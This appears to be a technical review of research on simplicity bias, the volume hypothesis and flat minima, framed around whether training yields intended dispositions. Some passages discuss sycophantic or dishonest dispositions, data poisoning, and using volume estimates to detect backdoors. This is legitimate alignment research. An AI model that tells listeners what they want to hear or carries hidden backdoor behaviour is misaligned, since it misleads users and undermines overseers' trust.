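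How close a function's probability comes to its upper limit depends on how we choose the function. Dingle and colleagues expect a function found by drawing random weights to be fairly close, at least on a logarithmic scale. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, this is because outputs far below their limit come only from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs have little total probability. But a function picked from the full list of possibilities is likely to be well below its limit. Developers choose an alignment target because they want it, so the expectation about random draws doesn't apply to it. Showing that the target is simple would rule out one reason for it to occupy little of parameter space, but would not show that it occupies a lot.

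The bound also doesn't prove that a network favors any functions, because if all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, none would exceed its limit in the table. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that a single threshold unit with no bias term does favor some functions. They showed that the number of the $2^n$ input combinations that make the unit output 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to $2^n - 1$.

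This is easy to check with two inputs. Suppose the first weight is larger, ignoring signs. The unit then outputs 1 for three of the four input combinations if both weights are positive, two if only the first is positive, one if only the second is, and none if neither is. These four sign patterns are equally likely, so each count of 1s has probability 1/4. With seven inputs, each count has probability 1/128. "Always 0" is the only function with a count of zero, so its probability is the full 1/128, while for a count of 64 the same probability is divided among many functions.

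### The bias depends on the architecture

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared random networks across many architectures. Most of the networks had two inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1. They calculated each network's output at a grid of points to produce a grayscale image, and counted the image as complex if it had a lot of fine detail. Three other measures of complexity, including compressibility, gave closely matching results.

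With ReLUs, nearly every random network produced a smooth image, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. When Teney and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with sine waves or with tanh, a function that maps any number to between −1 and 1, the images' complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers in language models do, raised it. Making the layers wider had no effect.

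They also built a network whose parameters directly set the strength and position of waves of every frequency. This network can also represent smooth images, but with randomly drawn parameters it produces images that look like static, and it was practically useless after training. How much of parameter space a simple function occupies therefore depends on how the parameters encode functions, and a function that is common under one encoding can be extremely rare under another.

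Language models seem to inherit the bias from their components. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and found them fairly repetitive. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLUs made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. Repetitive gibberish is very unlike any behavior a developer would want, so these results are evidence about the architecture and not about useful skills.

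A bias toward simple functions can also hurt generalization. In one task, networks had to add several whole numbers, divide the total by 10, 7 or 4, and decide whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. Smaller divisors make the answer switch more often as the total rises. ReLU networks could fit the training examples for all three divisors but generalized well only for 10. After Teney and colleagues adjusted how strongly networks with other activation functions favored complexity, some of those networks learned all three versions. Others still failed, so matching a network's bias to the task's complexity isn't enough to ensure that it generalizes.

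In another experiment, each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a colored band, and both the digit and the color predicted the correct answer. Networks with the strongest bias toward simplicity relied on the color, which is easier to read. Networks with an intermediate bias made the most use of the digit, as the researchers wanted.

### Weakening the bias in a single network

Changing the architecture changes many things at once, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of simplicity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture fixed and varied only the spread of the random weights. They used networks with ten layers of tanh units and the same set of seven-input functions. When the weights are large, such a network enters a *chaotic regime*, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer,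 so similar inputs can get unrelated outputs.

With a standard deviation of 1, the network favored simple functions about as much as a ReLU network does. At 8, deep in the chaotic regime, the preference was weaker, but Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. The average probability is only $2^{-128}$, so even those functions would each appear about three times in $10^{14}$ draws.

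Nearly all the draws went to complex functions because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their combined probability is proportional to

$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel and a random network is equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution of complexity at a standard deviation of 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, a level of complexity 100 bits higher is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely.

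The flat distribution and the finding by Teney and colleagues that virtually all random ReLU networks are simple seem to conflict because the two groups measured different things. The flat distribution comes from scoring yes-or-no outputs on 128 input combinations, while Teney and colleagues looked for fine detail in a continuous image. In the seven-input case, any particular simple function is far more likely than any particular complex one, but a random network isn't especially likely to be simple.

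Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and one picked at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. The chaotic network made significantly more errors than the one with the stronger bias on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Larger starting weights and extra layers also increased errors on handwritten digits and small photographs.

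These results fit the view of Pakman and colleagues that when solutions that generalize well fill most of the low-loss volume, simplicity bias is the cause. Scherlis and Belrose similarly suggest that the architecture makes simple functions abundant, and that training only has to lower the loss without distorting their shares of the volume. But the starting weights also affect how training proceeds, so the experiment doesn't settle whether trained networks have the same bias as random ones.

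### Simple compared with what?

The bound applies only when the rule that turns parameters into functions is itself simple. Dingle and colleagues tested a complex rule by filling a 32-by-32 table with random +1s and −1s, multiplying it by strings of 32 zeros and ones, and recording a 1 wherever the result was at least zero and a 0 elsewhere. Over half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The table determined which outputs were common, and it takes 1,024 bits to write down, compared with at most 32 for any output.

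A pretrained language model is in a similar position. If we make small random changes to its weights and ask which behaviors result, the rule connecting changes to behaviors includes all the pretrained weights, which may be billions of numbers. The bound in its usual form then no longer applies. Dingle and colleagues derive it from a more general one, which in simplified notation is

$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f \mid M) + c}$$

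where $K(f \mid M)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$ for someone who already has the rule $M$, and $c$ is a constant. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* uses this kind of complexity in biology, for the chance that one observable form changes into another.

In a pretrained model, this suggests that a behavior is simple if it can be described briefly in terms of what the model already represents. Describing how to reply in French from scratch would take a dictionary and a grammar, but a single instruction might be enough for a model that has already learned French. None of these experiments tested this on a pretrained model, and Mingard and colleagues think the recent success of models such as GPT-4 probably owes much to biases that come from training, in addition to the simplicity bias of random networks.

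### What this suggests about dispositions

These studies didn't test values either, so any prediction about dispositions is an inference from results on much simpler functions. Suppose each of the seven inputs records a feature of a request, such as whether it mentions a weapon or whether the user is a child, and an output of 1 means "refuse". "Always refuse" is then a constant function, which has the highest limit in the table. "Refuse if the last feature is present" has a lower limit but is still very simple.

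A random network is much less likely to implement a rule with many exceptions. There are about $2.3 \times 10^{14}$ ways to pick ten of the 128 combinations as exceptions to "always refuse". The probabilities of all these rules can't add up to more than 1, so on average each has a probability of at most $4 \times 10^{-15}$. Exceptions that follow a pattern may be more likely, but most sets of ten don't follow one.

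The same calculation applies if the output means "add -s to make the plural" and the exceptions are irregular nouns. It depends only on the function, whether we call that function a skill or a value. Fluent English includes a huge number of arbitrary facts about words, so by this reasoning it should occupy a tiny volume of parameter space. Once those facts are in place, many dispositions would take far less to describe than the facts themselves.

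Even "always refuse" is simple only for a model that has already learned language, because refusing requires writing a coherent sentence. As with the conditional share, the relevant measure is how much complexity the disposition adds to a network that is already competent.

Whether honesty is a short rule depends on what the model represents. If it represents what is true, "say what is true" could be short. But if it also represents what people want to hear, "say what the listener wants to hear" could be just as short. The bound would then give both rules similar limits, so we couldn't use it to determine which one has more volume. If human raters reward answers that sound right, both being right and sounding right may fit the training data. The colored-digit experiment suggests that the one that is easier to compute would then have an advantage.

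A detailed set of human values would take an extremely long description to specify from scratch. After pretraining, the description might be much shorter, because it could refer to what the model has learned from a great deal of text about how people judge difficult cases. That text also describes many other sets of values, but picking one out of a million takes only about 20 bits. Any part of the intended values that the text doesn't settle would take additional bits to specify.

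## Does training find solutions in proportion to their volume?

Developers train networks with gradient descent instead of drawing weights at random, so a behavior's volume predicts its likelihood only if gradient descent tends to reach regions in proportion to their volume. The idea that it does is part of the *volume hypothesis*, a name researchers have given to several different claims.

### Versions of the hypothesis

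The strong version is that training draws samples from the *Bayesian posterior*. In Bayesian statistics, we start from a prior distribution over parameter settings, which here is the initialization measure, and reweight every setting by how well it explains the data. If $\rho(\theta)$ is the density of the initialization measure and $L(\theta)$ is the loss added up over the training examples, the posterior density is

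$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \rho(\theta)\, e^{-L(\theta)}$$

If we accept only parameter settings that fit every training example, the posterior is the initialization measure restricted to those settings. If training sampled from this posterior, the probability that it produces a disposition would equal the disposition's share of the initialization measure among those settings.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. They prefer a *basin version*, in which the probability that training reaches each separate low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, but training doesn't sample evenly within the region it reaches.

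Pakman and colleagues use the name for the claim that, among the networks that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up most of the volume. This *generalization version* could be true even if volume had no effect on which networks training finds. Some of the experiments below support it but are evidence against the strong version.

### Why the strong version fails inside a curved basin

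Suppose the loss is a bowl with two parameters, $L = \frac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2 + 4\theta_2^2)$, which curves four times as sharply along $\theta_2$ as along $\theta_1$. Gradient descent with tiny steps shrinks each parameter exponentially, at a rate equal to the curvature:

$$\theta_1(t) = \theta_1(0)\,e^{-t}, \qquad \theta_2(t) = \theta_2(0)\,e^{-4t}$$

If the starting values have a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, then at time 1 the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.018, a ratio of 20. At time 2 the ratio is about 400. The posterior, which combines the same starting distribution with the loss, has standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.45, a ratio of only 1.6. Trained networks therefore lie close to a line along the flat direction, while posterior samples fill an oval.

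Real training is also noisy, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if this noise stayed constant over time and were equally strong in every direction, SGD would follow the Langevin equation, which physicists use for particles jostled by heat. At the right noise level, SGD's long-run distribution would then be the posterior, so the strong version would hold.

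In the bowl, noise of variance $s$ in a direction with curvature $h$ gives a long-run variance proportional to $s/h$. Equal noise makes the variance along $\theta_1$ four times that along $\theta_2$, which matches the shape of the bowl. But Scherlis and Belrose point out that in practice the noise is stronger in steeper directions. If the noise variance is four times as large along $\theta_2$, the trained networks spread equally in both directions, even though the bowl is oval. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) similarly describes SGD with a constant step size as moving toward an optimum and then bouncing around nearby, with a spread that approximates the posterior only if the settings are right.

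None of this matters much if all the networks in a basin behave alike. Which basin training ends up in is a separate problem. For example, a loss landscape with one parameter, running from 0 to 10, might have a ridge at 5, with a low-loss floor 1 unit wide in the left basin and 0.1 units wide in the right. With evenly spread starting points and no noise, half of the training runs would end in each basin, even though one floor is ten times as wide as the other.

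If noise could carry a network back and forth over the ridge, the ratio would eventually reach about ten to one, but Scherlis and Belrose note that this would take unrealistically long for deep networks. The basin version therefore holds only if regions with more low-loss volume also attract training from proportionally more starting points.

### Comparing trained networks with the posterior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the strong version by comparing what networks do rather than their weights. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd from even, stopping as soon as it classified all of them correctly. They repeated this a million times from different random starts and recorded how each trained network labeled the same 100 test images. They then counted how often each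 of the $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible labelings came up.

Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly describes randomly initialized networks with infinitely wide layers. They drew a million labelings from this model as well.

The trained networks got 1.88% of the test labels wrong on average, and the posterior samples got 1.61% wrong. The two methods had 913 labelings in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior samples. For the most common labelings, the probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues also found that these probabilities were strongly correlated for other training algorithms and architectures, and on film reviews and photographs of clothing.

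The agreement is less surprising than the number of possible labelings, $10^{30}$, suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. If ten images were hard and the other 90 almost never caused errors, only $2^{10}$, or 1,024, labelings would be likely. Any two methods that classified well and struggled with the same ten images would then mostly produce the same labelings. The experiment also couldn't compare labelings with many errors, because the trained networks never produced them.

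### Guess and check

*Guess and check* means drawing random weights until one setting fits the training data. It samples the restricted initialization measure exactly, without a Gaussian process, so it directly shows what a typical network that fits the data does. But the number of draws needed rises very quickly with the amount of data. If a random network's answers to yes-or-no questions were like coin flips, fitting 32 examples would take about 4.3 billion draws on average.

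*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports that guess and check got test accuracies comparable to those of SGD on small training sets. Pattern Search, another method that doesn't use gradients, got similar results. The paper concludes that good generalization doesn't depend strongly on the training algorithm.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the close match to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives the network very large outputs. The usual loss for a two-way choice is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one. The size of its slope is $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.27 when $m$ is 1 but only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ when $m$ is 20. With outputs this large, training almost stops once the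 network classifies every example correctly, even if the boundary between the two classes passes very close to some of them.

Peleg and Hein used SGD to train 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image classifier, to tell 0s from 7s using 16 images, and found another 2,000 by guess and check. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and the guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3%. The guess-and-check average stayed about the same, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by a positive number doesn't change which class gets the higher score.

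SGD keeps lowering the loss after the network fits the training data, while guess and check accepts the first network that makes no errors. To make the comparison fairer, Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, when its losses, adjusted for the scale of the weights, were similar to those from guess and check. Among networks with similar adjusted losses, the SGD ones still generalized better. Peleg and Hein also used SGD to continue training networks from guess and check, which already fit the data perfectly. This improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, and they ended up no different from networks trained in the ordinary way. The networks that SGD finds must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume that fits these training sets.

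They repeated the comparison with two other architectures and up to 32 training images. Making networks wider helped SGD but had little effect on guess and check or on the probability that a random network fits the data. Adding layers made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or didn't help it.

### Counting networks with more training data

Wang–Landau sampling, which estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test performance, can handle larger training sets. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied it to small networks that classify 40 points arranged in two spirals. The trained networks scored 71% to 78% on new points, while the average network by volume at the same training loss scored 83% to 87%. Networks sampled by volume would therefore have generalized better on average than the trained ones, the reverse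 of what Peleg and Hein found.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, which appeared in a journal in 2026, extended the method to larger networks. They treated the weights as the coordinates of atoms and used a simulation technique from chemistry to move all of them at once. For each level of training loss, they compared trained networks with the *high-entropy states*, meaning the test performance that occupied the most volume. These were their main tests:

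| Task | Parameters | Training examples | High-entropy states compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating spirals | 116 (smallest) | 40 | Better |
| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | Better |
| Handwritten digits | 362 | 250 | Generally better |
| Properties of polymers | 38,501 | 449 | Slightly better or about the same |

The advantage shrank as networks got wider. In a separate spiral task with 250 training points, it was clear when the hidden layers had 30 units each but had disappeared by 1,000 units, when the network had more than a million parameters.

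These results support the generalization version of the hypothesis, because networks that generalized well took up most of the low-loss volume. But they count against the strong version, because training fell short of the high-entropy states, and it would have matched them if it had been sampling by volume.

The comparison also depends on how well the networks are trained. In the separate spiral task, Yang and colleagues used Adam because SGD performed much worse. Peleg and Hein had raised SGD's accuracy by nearly 13 points just by changing the starting weights.

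Pakman and colleagues suggested the amount of data might explain the conflict, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. They tested networks whose weights were all +1 or −1 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with 30, 300 or 600 training images divided equally among ten classes. The base model had one convolutional layer, which looks for small patterns across an image, followed by two ordinary layers. They also tested a deeper model with an extra convolutional layer and a wider one with 128 hidden units instead of 64.

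For each combination, they used Wang–Landau sampling to find the test accuracy with the most volume among networks that fitted every training image. The volume fell so fast on either side of this peak that a randomly drawn fitting network would almost certainly score close to it. They compared the peak with the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent, either on all the training data at once (GD) or on small batches (SGD). Both adjusted a real-valued copy of each weight but used only its sign to calculate the network's output. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

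| Images | Model | MNIST: most volume | GD | SGD | Fashion-MNIST: most volume | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
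| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient descent did better in every comparison, by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that as the amount of data grows, the architecture matters more and the training algorithm less.

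The trend is less clear than this suggests. Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, four of the twelve gaps widened, including both gaps for the deeper model on MNIST. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. The ratio of error rates rose on MNIST, where the base model's most voluminous networks made 1.7 times as many errors as GD with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

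The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either. High-entropy states did better than training with only 40 data points in the work of Zhang and of Yang and colleagues, but worse with 600 images in the binary networks. The number of examples per parameter fits the results somewhat better. High-entropy states won in Yang and colleagues' digit task, which had about 0.7 examples per parameter, and were close to training in their polymer task, which had 0.01. Training won in the binary base model, which had 0.008 with 600 images. But the million-parameter network had far fewer examples per parameter than any of these and still produced a tie, so the task and the quality of the training must matter too.

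### What theorems say about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem simple enough for proofs. The goal is to recover an unknown matrix, or table of numbers, from a few weighted sums of its entries. The network's guess is a product of $d$ weight matrices, where $d$ is the network's depth. Its width, $k$, is the size of the dimension that neighboring matrices share. Some versions of the network also apply an activation function between the multiplications.

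The unknown matrix has low *rank*, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of a single row. For example, if a two-by-two matrix of rank one has 1 and 2 in its first row and starts its second row with 3, the last entry has to be 6. Without the restriction on rank, the last entry could be any number.

Their first theorem is about width. Let $F$ be the event that a random network fits the measurements to within a fixed tolerance, and $G$ the event that it gets the unmeasured part of the matrix right. For activation functions with $\sigma(-x) = -\sigma(x)$, such as tanh or no activation at all, and Gaussian weights scaled to the width,

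$$\Pr(G \mid F) - \Pr(G) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

The difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so in a very wide network, fitting the data doesn't help predict the rest. With two weight matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of $k$ random terms. As $k$ grows, the entries become independent Gaussian numbers, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. Gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the matrix when there are two weight matrices, no activation and suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues therefore describe this as the first formal proof of a case where guess and check does worse than gradient descent.

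Their second theorem is about depth, for networks with no activation function and an unknown matrix of rank one:

$$1 - \Pr(G \mid F) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Guess and check almost always succeeds here if the network is deep enough. Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the differences build up with each layer. If each layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the first would be stretched more than 3,000 times as much after 20 layers. The product of many random matrices is therefore nearly rank one, and the measurements are enough to determine which rank-one matrix it should be.

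The experiments with five-by-five matrices and 15 measurements followed the same pattern. But the depth theorem assumes the kind of target that deep random products favor. If the unknown matrix had several equally important components, that preference would presumably make it harder to find. The width theorem doesn't cover ReLUs. It also keeps the tolerance fixed as the width grows, so guess and check might still succeed at any given width if the tolerance is tight enough.

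Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favorable result for ReLU networks with weights drawn uniformly from a fixed range. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, and we draw a random network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits $n$ examples. With high probability, the fraction of new inputs that it gets wrong is at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

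times a constant and some logarithmic factors.

The proof counts how many large networks contain a working copy of the small one. A strongly negative bias and small incoming weights can switch off any unit the copy doesn't need, so that its ReLU always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights then have no effect and can take any value. If the small network is 10 units wide and the large one is 1,000, this frees 99% of the weights between hidden layers. The small solution therefore has a huge number of near-copies, while the chance that a badly generalizing network fits all the data falls exponentially as $n$ grows.

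If that small network has 3 layers and the large one has 10, the numerator is 300,000. The large network has about ten million parameters, so the bound is much better than one based on the number of parameters, but it guarantees nothing until there are more than 300,000 examples. It also gets looser as the large network gets wider or deeper. Madhow and Wang extend the bound to training sets with some wrong labels. If few enough labels are wrong, a random network that fits the wrong ones can still be right on most new inputs.

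The effects of width and depth differ too much between these studies to support a general rule. Extra width made the networks with the most volume worse in Zhang's experiments, but slightly better in most of Pakman and colleagues' experiments. Extra depth helped in Zhang's experiments and hurt in Peleg and Hein's.

### Predicting training from volume

Suppose that 99.9% of the volume of networks that fit some training data is dishonest in a certain situation and 0.1% is honest. If training sampled by volume, developers would get an honest network about once in a thousand attempts. If volume predicted training outcomes as accurately as it did for the most common labelings in the study by Mingard and colleagues, the actual rate would probably be between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. But in Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD regularly found networks that a random draw would almost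 never produce. A small share of the volume that fits the data is therefore weak evidence that training will miss a target, especially when there is little data. A large share is somewhat better evidence that training will hit it, although the networks Yang and colleagues trained often performed worse than the level that was most common by volume.

None of these experiments directly tested the basin version, so it could still be right. A direct test would count how often training ends in each of several separate low-loss regions and compare the counts with the regions' volumes.

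All of the experiments also tested networks on inputs similar to the training data. It is unknown whether training follows volume on unfamiliar inputs, where many questions about honesty arise. Developers usually train dispositions into a model after pretraining, so that training doesn't start from a random draw from the initialization measure. Some of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own outputs, and there is even less reason to expect this to resemble sampling.

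The networks were also small. The largest was an image classifier with more than 20 million parameters, and Mingard and colleagues only approximated its posterior. The largest network in which anyone estimated the volumes by sampling had just over a million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Pythia 31M. Even for the binary networks, the longest Wang–Landau run took 645 hours. Since the comparison between training and volume came out differently depending on the network, the data and the starting weights, it cannot reliably be extrapolated to a language model with billions of parameters.

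## Are the largest low-loss regions the ones that behave as intended?

Even if training favored large regions of parameter space, this would help developers only if the networks in those regions behaved as intended on inputs outside the training data. Most of the evidence on this question comes from studies of whether image classifiers in large regions label new images more accurately.

### The case for flatness

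A solution is *flat* if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and *sharp* if the loss rises quickly. Flat solutions tend to have larger low-loss regions. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat solutions generalize better, and *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) explains why in terms of description length. If the loss barely changes when a weight moves, we can round that weight coarsely with little effect on the loss. A weight that can move ten times as far takes about 3.3 fewer bits to write down. Statistical models that take fewer bits to describe tend to generalize better, so flat solutions should too.

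Keskar and colleagues tested this on six image and speech classifiers. They trained each one with small batches of 256 examples and again with large batches containing 10% of the training data. The large-batch networks had lower test accuracy in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. To measure sharpness, the researchers searched a tiny box around each solution for the point with the highest loss. The rise in loss was roughly 9 to 220 times as large for the large-batch networks. Keskar and colleagues suggest that small batches make training noisy enough to knock a network out of a narrow basin but not out of a wide one.

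Huang and colleagues explain the link through the boundaries between classes, which shift when the weights change slightly. If the loss is flat around a network's weights, the training examples must be far enough from the boundaries to keep their labels despite these shifts, and similar new examples will probably keep theirs too.

### Where the link breaks

Because rescaling a network's layers can make it look sharper without changing what it does, later researchers looked for measures that rescaling doesn't affect. One of these, adaptive sharpness, measures how much the loss rises when each weight is changed in proportion to its size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) applied it to several groups of modern networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Among 56 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, sharpness either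 had almost no correlation with test error or had a negative correlation, with flatter networks tending to make more errors.

They also examined 71 versions of CLIP (a model pretrained on captioned images) that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The sharper versions consistently did better on unusual images such as sketches. The likely reason is that smaller training steps preserved more of what CLIP had learned in pretraining, which helps with unusual images, and also tended to leave the network at a sharper point.

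Their experiment with BERT, an early language model, is the closest to the problem of dispositions. They compared 50 copies trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds. All of them did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but on one set of questions designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, accuracy ranged from about 5% to 55%. The correlation between sharpness and error on these questions was no higher than 0.04, so sharpness was almost no help in predicting which copies relied on shortcuts.

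In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) conclude that sharpness also partly measures how precise a function has to be. When they trained networks to separate two classes of points, tightening the boundary between the classes made the networks sharper, even when the networks classified every new point correctly. On photographs, common techniques for improving generalization often produced networks that were both sharper and more accurate. If they are right, a model that makes a fine distinction, such as helping a chemistry student but not a poisoner who asks a similar question, might have a smaller low-loss region around it than one that ignores the difference.

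Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, proved that a small change in architecture can determine whether all the flattest solutions generalize. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, where each input is a list of −1s and +1s and the right answer is the product of the first two numbers. If the hidden units have no bias terms and there are enough training examples, all the flattest solutions generalize, but once the units have biases, some of the flattest solutions only memorize the training examples.

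Wen and colleagues prove that a network that memorizes its training examples can be as flat as any solution that fits the data. Suppose each input has 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1. One such network gives every training example its own hidden unit, with weights equal to that example and a bias of −29. For its own example, the unit's weighted sum is 30, so it outputs 1. For any other input the sum is at most 28, so it outputs 0. With 100 training examples, the network gets those 100 inputs right and outputs 0 for the other billion or so. Another solution is equally flat and gets every input right, so flatness can't distinguish the two.

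### Networks trained to fail

Poisoning experiments provide better evidence in favor of large regions. Huang and colleagues trained networks to classify the training set correctly and a separate *poison set* incorrectly. The poison set contains ordinary examples from the same source. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to an example's correct label, the loss is

$$L = (1-\beta)\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{training set}}\left[-\log p\right] + \beta\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{poison set}}\left[-\log (1-p)\right]$$

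where $\beta$ is the share of each batch that comes from the poison set. The second term is small only if the network gives the correct label a low probability.

An ordinary network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly on photographs of house numbers, but the ordinary network got 97.1% of test images right and the poisoned one 28.2%. The regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones. With 270,000 parameters, a radius 9% longer in every direction is enough to produce this difference.

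In a simpler task with points arranged in spirals, Huang and colleagues saved copies of a network at regular intervals during ordinary training and started the poisoned training from each copy. They found a solution near every copy that generalized badly. Ordinary training reached none of these solutions, which they attribute to the solutions' tiny volumes.

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using a network with 3.4 million parameters and their own volume estimate. The poisoned network again ended up with the smaller volume, but its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps. They think the poison term at first just slowed learning, and that the volume dropped once the network began to overfit.

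The difference also appeared when they measured volume on clean training images, which both networks classified well. The measurement could therefore detect poor generalization without any examples of it. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and other hidden behavior in models.

But poisoned networks fail in an unusual way. They label the training images correctly and similar images incorrectly, which requires boundaries that wind between the two. Huang and colleagues found that correctly labeled training points often sat on small "islands" surrounded by the other class. A model that tells people what they want to hear can follow one consistent rule, without a separate exception for each question. The poisoning results therefore suggest that haphazard failures occupy little volume, but they are much weaker evidence about consistent but wrong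 rules.

Huang and colleagues also built a task in which the good solution was the sharp one. Red and blue points formed rings, and a circle between them separated the colors perfectly. When the gap between the rings was wide, networks reliably found the circle. When the gap was so narrow that the circle had to pass close to many points, training instead produced irregular boundaries that picked out red points individually and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones.

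### Solutions found with more data

A poisoned network has to fit the poison set as well as the training set. The extra examples alone might shrink its low-loss region, even if their labels were correct. Fan and colleagues therefore compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labeled data.

One study trained networks on sets of 60 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits, then measured the region around each network where loss on the smallest set stayed low. All the networks had low loss on that set. Those trained on all 60,000 images averaged 97.7% accuracy on test images, while those trained on 60 averaged 67.5%. Yet the low-loss regions around the 60-image networks were far larger. Low loss also extended further from these networks by most other measures, including the average and shortest distances over random directions.

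The pattern continued with larger datasets and also appeared on CIFAR-10, house numbers and photographs of clothing. Whichever dataset Fan and colleagues used to measure volume, networks trained on exactly that dataset had larger regions than networks trained on more data. Better solutions already existed in the small dataset's low-loss region, but training on that dataset didn't find them.

Adding data shrank or eliminated the low-loss regions around networks that hadn't trained on the new images, so the largest regions were then those around networks trained on the larger dataset.

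The regions that training found also got smaller as the dataset grew. The largest radius $r_{\max}$ that Fan and colleagues measured around a trained network followed an approximate power law in the number of training examples $D$:

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha}$$

This held over a thousandfold range of dataset sizes. The table shows some of the exponents, along with the test accuracy after training on 0.1% of the data and on all of it.

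| Task and network | $\alpha$ | Accuracy with 0.1% | Accuracy with all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | −0.18 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Digits, convolutional | −0.09 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 23.0% | 75.5% |
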